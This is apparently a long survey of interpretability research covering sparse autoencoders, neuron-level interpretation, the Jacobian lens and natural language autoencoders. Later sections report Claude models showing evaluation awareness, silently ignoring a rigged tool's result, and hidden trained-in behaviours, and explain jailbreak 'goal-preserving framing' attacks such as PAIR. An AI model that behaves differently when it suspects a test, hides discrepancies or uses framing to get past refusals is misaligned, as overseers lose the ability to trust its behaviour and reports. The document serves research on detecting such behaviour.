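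Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test of *sparse probing*, training a classifier on a small number of dictionary features, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared the resulting classifiers with five ordinary methods on the same activations.

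With 113 tasks and many possible dictionaries, sparse features were bound to win somewhere by luck, so the researchers tested whether adding sparse probes to the available methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first with sparse probes among the options and then without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without the option. The option also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When many labels were wrong, a sparse probe did no better than an ordinary one.

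On eight tasks with a shift between training and test data, sparse probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. One feature detected mentions of a living room in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC was 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would work poorly in French.

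Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse features on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and sparse probes won on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when every method saw only the last token. When they let the ordinary probe combine tokens too, by learning how much weight to put on each one, the sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results repeatedly disappeared during the project once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

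Peng and colleagues attribute these losses to the fact that the features are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain more information about the text than the activation does. The features could outperform a probe only by making the relevant information easier to find, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Losing to a probe is therefore a good reason to use the probe for detection, but only weak evidence that the features aren't real.

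### Splitting and absorption

Researchers can test whether a dictionary of features behaves as a list of the model's own units should, even though they have no such list to compare it with.

The features in a dictionary depend on its size, though they should not. A feature in a small dictionary often becomes several more specific features in a larger one, which is called *feature splitting*. Researchers have also trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's directions and found that it could break them down further.

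Feature absorption is worse, because it leaves features with misleading descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". A small calculation shows how the sparsity penalty causes the trouble. Let $a$ be the model's direction for "starts with L" and $b$ its direction for "lion", each of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "lion" the activation is $a+b$, and two codes rebuild it perfectly:

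| Dictionary | Active features on "lion" | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | Both, with coefficients of 1 | 2 |
| $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ | Only the second, with a coefficient of 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second code has a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or sums their coefficients, and an encoder can produce it in one step. Reading the direction $a-b$ gives 1 on other L words and 0 on "lion", so the "starts with L" feature stays off where the specific feature is active. Anyone who trusts the description "starts with L" will conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "lion", even though a linear probe along $a$ would give 1 on every L word, including "lion". Absorption may therefore be one reason why single features perform worse than probes.

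Matryoshka training reduces absorption, and Smith and colleagues considered it one of the more promising developments. It doesn't show which level of detail is right.

### The same data with another seed

If a dictionary listed the model's real features, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the *seed*, which determines the random starting weights. The researchers paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

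Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30%. Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a good interpretability score, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses many features a person would find meaningful.

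Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report results that look less damaging in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and counted how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. But their matching rule was looser, because it compared only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

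The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. They tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and switching them off barely changed the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable features. Together, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, using 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. They also covered the plane each time, but their choice of directions within it was arbitrary, so a given direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

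This explains some of the disagreement between seeds but doesn't remove it, and reproducible features can still be wrong. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were the most stable in this study, with 81% of features reappearing nearly always and 0.3% hardly ever. But they also had the worst reconstructions, and the same kind of autoencoder did worst in Makelov and colleagues' editing test. Absorption should also recur with every seed, because it lowers the training loss.

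### Random models and random directions

Good interpretability scores are the usual evidence that features are real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence on models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the activations, and had a language model describe the features. They scored each description by showing the language model texts with certain tokens marked and asking whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

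In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. The gap was clearer in small models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removed any consistent information about the text from the activations.

The features did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. Those from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can recover that information. A random model's features can therefore be easy to interpret while describing only the text, so a high average score can't show that the autoencoder has found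 anything the model learned.

Reproducibility is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many descriptions still scored highly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version trained the decoder directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version nearly matched normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing with one feature (0.69 against 0.72). It also matched them on a test of editing facts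 (0.73 against 0.72), such as changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language Parisians speak.

The soft-frozen version is much less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with that feature, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. The soft-frozen version's encoder was also free to learn. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder, and scored around 0.6 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

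On sparse probing, however, a completely random decoder did as well as a trained one at one sparsity setting, where both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, at least one will track almost any common concept by chance. This result undermines sparse probing as evidence for real features, whether sparse features or simpler tools score higher.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, where the true features were known. They built the activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently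 of each other, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But the test shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and don't conclude that the method is worthless.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Peng and colleagues also point out that where sparse features lost to simpler tools, in AxBench, sparse probing and the search for harmful intent, the researchers had named the concept before using the tool to act on it. They argue that labelled examples or a plain instruction will usually work better for that. Unlike a probe, a dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts, which may include ones nobody has thought of.

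Their main example is a study of why people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on vectors that summarised whole headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. Another example is Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. This suggested that the model plans the rhyme ahead, and further interventions confirmed it.

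Several of the faults above matter less for such uses. A researcher can check a proposed hypothesis against the headlines without using the feature again, so a misleading description does little harm. Training with a second seed just provides more candidate hypotheses. The losses in detection and steering still stand, but the argument also explains them.

Some researchers had wanted to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that the model never lies. This argument doesn't make that possible, because it would require a dictionary with no gaps, and splitting, absorption and seed dependence are all evidence against one. If a search of the dictionary finds no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception along a direction that wasn't found in this training run. The argument also doesn't resolve the problem raised by the tests on random models, since a readable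 feature may reflect only the text.

The size of autoencoders' advantage in discovery is also uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature which seemed to separate human from AI writing was active mainly on full stops, and found that the AI texts in their dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human texts did. They reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it. But they already knew what to look for, so it is unclear whether they would have spotted the problem with the probe alone.

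## What can replace a learned dictionary?

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. If people can interpret neurons after all, they can avoid many of the faults of sparse autoencoders, including the need to train a second network, reconstruction error, and a list of features that changes with the random seed. In 2026 several groups returned to interpreting neurons directly. Others built tools that translate an activation into words instead of looking for a fixed list of units.

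### What counts as a neuron

Marks and colleagues found that explaining subject-verb agreement took far fewer dictionary features than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and attributed much of the gap to how earlier researchers had defined a neuron. They had used the entries of an MLP layer's final output, where the layer's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

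The rest of the gap came from the way researchers score components. Attribution relies on gradients, which can miss a component that matters. For example, many current models replace the ReLU with the smoother SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $x=-1.28$ the SiLU reaches its minimum of $-0.28$, so its slope is zero, and any component that produced this input gets a score of zero. Averaging the gradient over ten points, as Marks and colleagues did, reduces such errors, but it takes ten backward passes through the model and the result can still be noisy.

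Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds $\sigma(x)$ at its current value while it computes the gradient. Here that value is 0.22, so the score is $-1.28\times0.22=-0.28$, which equals the function's output. RelP treats attention weights and the rescaling step the same way, and it needs only one backward pass. The approximation affects only which neurons the researchers select, and they test the resulting circuit on the real model.

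With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference between verb forms, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. The neuron circuits were therefore about as small as circuits of dictionary features. In a second experiment, the model answered questions that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The team found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and changed the model's answer by steering them.

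These results show that few neurons matter for a given task, but not that each neuron has one meaning, since a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons could pass the same tests.

### One main job

In current models a neuron usually takes two readings of the stream $h$ and multiplies them:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h).$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $g$, $u$ and $w$ are vectors fixed in training. The first reading acts as a gate, so the neuron adds almost nothing when that reading is far below zero. The second can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add $w$ or subtract it. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's *poles* and often describe them separately.

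In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and warns against treating any single score as precise. The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor stops counting it. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

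The more important part of the essay is its account of why one neuron responds to things that look unrelated. Under superposition, features can share a neuron simply because they are rarely active together, so the mixture may be arbitrary. Cammarata argues that most mixtures arise by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

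The strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. Language models have many more concepts to represent, so this result may not hold for them.

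*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its MLP layers are divided into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

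As a rough comparison, replacing a single layer's activations with Cunningham and colleagues' reconstructions raised Pythia-70M's loss by about 15%, though their autoencoder was an early one and the model was tiny.

To find out what the surviving neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were clearly polysemantic.

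AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with dictionary features, this test is easy because the comparison is with random text. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. The simulated values repaired 73% of what the researchers estimated to be the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This test is better evidence than a readability score because it measures whether the description captures something the model uses.

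### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually describe a neuron by reading the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also translated the vector $w$ into words with the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what a vector in the middle of a model makes the model more likely to output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes "John". An automated description based on activating texts did not mention the name.

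In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This test only counts concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron that promotes legal terms at one pole and baking terms at the other would pass, although earlier researchers would have called it polysemantic. The lens also describes effects on words, so it could miss a neuron that mainly changes which tokens later attention heads attend to, as some dictionary features do.

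Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be readable even when it is distributed.

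Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. An agent or a similarity search picked the neurons using their activating texts, descriptions and lens readings, without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. The detection result matches the pattern for sparse features, which methods using labelled data usually outperform if someone has already named the concept.

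Neurons have a clearer advantage when a model changes, because researchers can compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning without training a new dictionary. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

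### A smaller share of a larger number

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or *dense*, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

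| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, which gives the roughly 20-fold increase in the table ($36\times21.5/37.9\approx20$).

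The figure of about 8% also depends on which neurons go into the total. Tigges and colleagues' model has a *shared expert*, a block that processes every token, which they left untouched. If the total includes the shared expert, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12%.

inneratom-ai raised a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

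This is consistent with the 2.9% measurement, but it weakens the inference that a model gets easier to explain as its share of active neurons falls. A person might have to consider 286,000 neurons to account for one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model, even if every neuron had a perfect description. Answering a specific question can require far fewer. Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons are compatible with the larger figure because they had to preserve only the choice between two verb forms. The other neurons were also set to their average values rather than to zero, which keeps whatever they contribute to every sentence of that kind.

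testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems that appear when a model meets something new. A neuron's rare second mode could matter a great deal in such a case, even though it hardly affects the average loss on ordinary text.

### Readable units, unreadable connections

A complete account of a model also has to cover how its units affect each other. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies an obstacle to this that would remain even with a perfect list of features. Features affect each other through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to represent them all without interference.

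Suppose a feature for Swahili text writes the direction $(1,0)$, and a later feature for chess openings reads along $(0.6,0.8)$. The dot product is 0.6, so judging by the weights, Swahili seems to activate the chess feature. But if the two never occur in the same text, or later steps cancel the effect, this connection does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues use the term *interference weight* for a connection that looks like part of the model's computation but is irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

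Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model in which they could score each connection by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. Their approach needs data as well as weights, because the weights alone don't show which connections are ever used. The same problem should affect neurons, which also interact through the residual stream.

Clean neurons and tangled connections can therefore exist in the same model. Linsefors (2026) argues for this combination in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reasoning that the stream has much more to compress than the MLP layers do and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons without weakening the case for superposition in the stream.

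Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are polysemantic. Turner and colleagues treat them as polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model supports this view, since its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes such low scores to older models and weaker tools. The 90% figure can't settle the disagreement because it depends on a judgement about what counts as one job. A better test would have people judge which things are related without knowing which neuron they came from, then check whether things that share a neuron are related more often than chance would produce. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

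### Regions instead of directions

Neurons and dictionary features both correspond to directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions instead. Their method, a *mixture of factor analyzers*, describes an activation $x$ by the region $k$ it falls in and its position within that region:

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the few directions in which activations in that region vary most, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. To see why this might help, suppose a model places the days of the week on a circle of radius 1 around $(10,0,0)$. One region with that centre and the directions $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ describes all seven days. A sparse autoencoder, whose coefficients can't be negative, would have to divide the circle among several features,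 and nothing would indicate that those features belong together.

The team trained mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered broad themes such as films, and others covered a single word in different contexts. The mixtures did better than large sparse autoencoders in tests of finding a given variable inside the model. On five of eight tasks, they also beat a strong method that uses labelled data.

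Shafran and colleagues steered the model by moving its activation part of the way towards a region's centre. This worked better than steering with sparse features in most settings, and often scored about twice as high. Moving 40% of the way also removes 40% of the original activation, so the change is less targeted than adding a vector. The size of the advantage may depend on how the sparse features were chosen, as it did in AxBench.

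### Reading out the words a model is about to use

A person still has to interpret a region, just as with a neuron or a feature. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), produces words directly. Multiplying an activation by the model's final matrix also produces words, but these can be misleading in the middle of a model because later layers have yet to transform the activation. The lens is meant to account for that transformation.

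Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement as a nudge: change the stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and record how the final layer moves. Averaging the response over many positions and prompts gives a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The reading is then $U J_\ell h_\ell$, a vector with one score for each token in the vocabulary, where $U$ is the model's final matrix. Suppose a middle layer stores "rabbit" as $(0,1)$, the later layers move the second entry into the first, and the final matrix's row for "rabbit" is $(1,0)$. Direct decoding, which skips $J_\ell$, gives "rabbit" a score of $(1,0)\cdot(0,1)=0$. The lens first turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$, so the score is 1. Since the lens is a single matrix at each layer, it works just as well on a neuron's output vector as on a whole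 activation.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude can report the patterns the lens reads out when asked what it is thinking about, and can change them on request. It is less able to report on the rest of its processing. They compare these patterns to the information that people can consciously access, but take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

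The lens is an average, so it can be wrong about a particular prompt, and some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. The new version also computes gradients using the same general approach as RelP. It was better than the original lens at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call this result preliminary.

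### Training a model to describe an activation

The lens can return only single tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses whole paragraphs to describe activations. Like a sparse autoencoder, a *natural language autoencoder* compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text.

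It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is words, which cannot change by tiny amounts. Training makes the descriptions that allow a better reconstruction more likely. If two descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.5, so training favours the first.

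Copies of the model produce nonsense at first because they have never received an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this, the descriptions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80%.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. A penalty for departing too far from the verbalizer's earlier behaviour helps keep the text readable, but the two copies could still develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Accuracy fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

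Another set of tests used activations whose content the researchers could predict, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

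The most serious fault is *confabulation*. Descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and training did not reduce the rate. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not contain. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means.

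One such test is to edit a description. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the "grab it" couplet from Anthropic's earlier work on rhymes, and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions to the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the two reconstructed activations as a steering vector. Adding it made the model end its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time.

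### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

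In another case, the model was told to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate analysis used the learned dictionary to check this hypothesis from the descriptions, and supported it by tracing the influence of sparse features.

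The audit also looked for *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

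Nobody can observe the model's awareness of being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of it changed when it should. The measure was higher on tests than on real conversations, fell when they made a test more realistic, and responded as expected when they steered the model's awareness directly. These results held even where the model's text almost never mentioned a test.

The measurement takes 50 random tokens from a transcript and flags the transcript if the description of any one token shows awareness. A false alarm rate of 1% per description would flag about 40% of transcripts by mistake, since $1-0.99^{50}\approx0.4$. But the measurement flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. False alarms therefore seem rare on that kind of text, though they could be more common on text that resembles a test.

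The team also had AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to be misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

Anthropic has continued to use internal readings in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score that high is supposed to mean that awareness influenced something the model did. But Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the behaviour changed, so it is hard to know how far to discount the audit's results.

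### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. They were willing to use methods that explain little about a model's mechanisms if those methods worked. Several of them had worked on the study in which a linear probe beat sparse features at detecting harmful requests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

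Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but that this had proved difficult. The team now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they write reveals less. Another is the need to explain incidents in which Claude and other systems misbehaved.

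Both decisions concern where research is likely to produce results soonest, so they don't refute Cammarata's more hopeful view of neurons. But they do mean that neither laboratory now relies on finding a complete list of features for its safety work. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it while its models are in use. Lindsey says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

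## How can a request's goal be separated from its framing?

Farzam and colleagues start from two properties that every request has, its goal and its framing, and train a network to separate them. They take their idea of framing from research on how people make decisions. Their approach differs from sparse autoencoders, which are used to find whatever features a model has, and from function vectors, which each capture a single task.

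### Framing in people

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

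Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for less as the number grows. Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 is then worth $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth $\sqrt{600}/3\approx8.2$, so the certain option looks better. When the outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth $-20$ and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth $-\tfrac23\sqrt{600}\approx-16.3$, so the gamble looks better.

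Slothuus notes that political scientists use "framing" in two senses. An *equivalency frame*, as in the disease problem, restates the same facts in different words. An *issue frame* draws attention to different considerations, for example by describing a new road in terms of shorter journeys or lost woodland.

Most jailbreak framings are closer to issue frames. Placing a request in a story or giving it an educational purpose adds something to it, so whether the goal has stayed the same is a matter of judgement. One harmless prompt in Farzam and colleagues' data asks for advice on avoiding drunk driving, written as a chapter of a workplace novel. They count the advice as the goal and the novel as the framing, but a novelist might reasonably say the goal was to get a chapter written.

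### Refusal as a weighted sum

Farzam and colleagues model refusal with an account of attitudes that Chong and Druckman used in a 2007 review of framing theory. On this account, people weigh several considerations, and framing changes the weights. If $T$ is the task that the goal specifies, the model's preference for complying is

$$\Pi=\omega(F)\cdot(r_T-b_T),$$

where $r_T$ lists the task's rewards on each consideration, $b_T$ lists its penalties, and $\omega(F)$ contains the weights that the framing $F$ produces. The model complies if $\Pi$ exceeds a threshold $U$.

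Suppose there are two considerations, being useful and avoiding harm, with a payoff $r_T-b_T$ of $(2,-3)$ and a threshold of 0. With weights of $(0.5,0.5)$,

$$\Pi=0.5\times2+0.5\times(-3)=-0.5,$$

so the model refuses. A framing that emphasises usefulness might change the weights to $(0.8,0.2)$. Then $\Pi=1.6-0.6=1.0$, and the model complies with the same request. If the weights always add up to 1, the model's answer changes when the weight on usefulness passes 0.6.

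Farzam and colleagues call exploiting this a *goal-preserving framing* attack. Such attacks are hard to detect because the prompts read like ordinary prose, unlike prompts with a string of meaningless tokens appended. Attackers can also automate them, as in a method called PAIR, where one language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target model's replies.

The formula shows how framing could change an answer, but it isn't evidence that language models work this way. Farzam and colleagues do not measure the payoffs or weights in any model, and their detector doesn't use them. The formula also assumes that framing doesn't change the payoff. But a stated purpose can be true, and answering a question about drug interactions may do less harm when a pharmacist asks it. A system that ignored all stated purposes would refuse some people it should help.

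### Prompts that share one property

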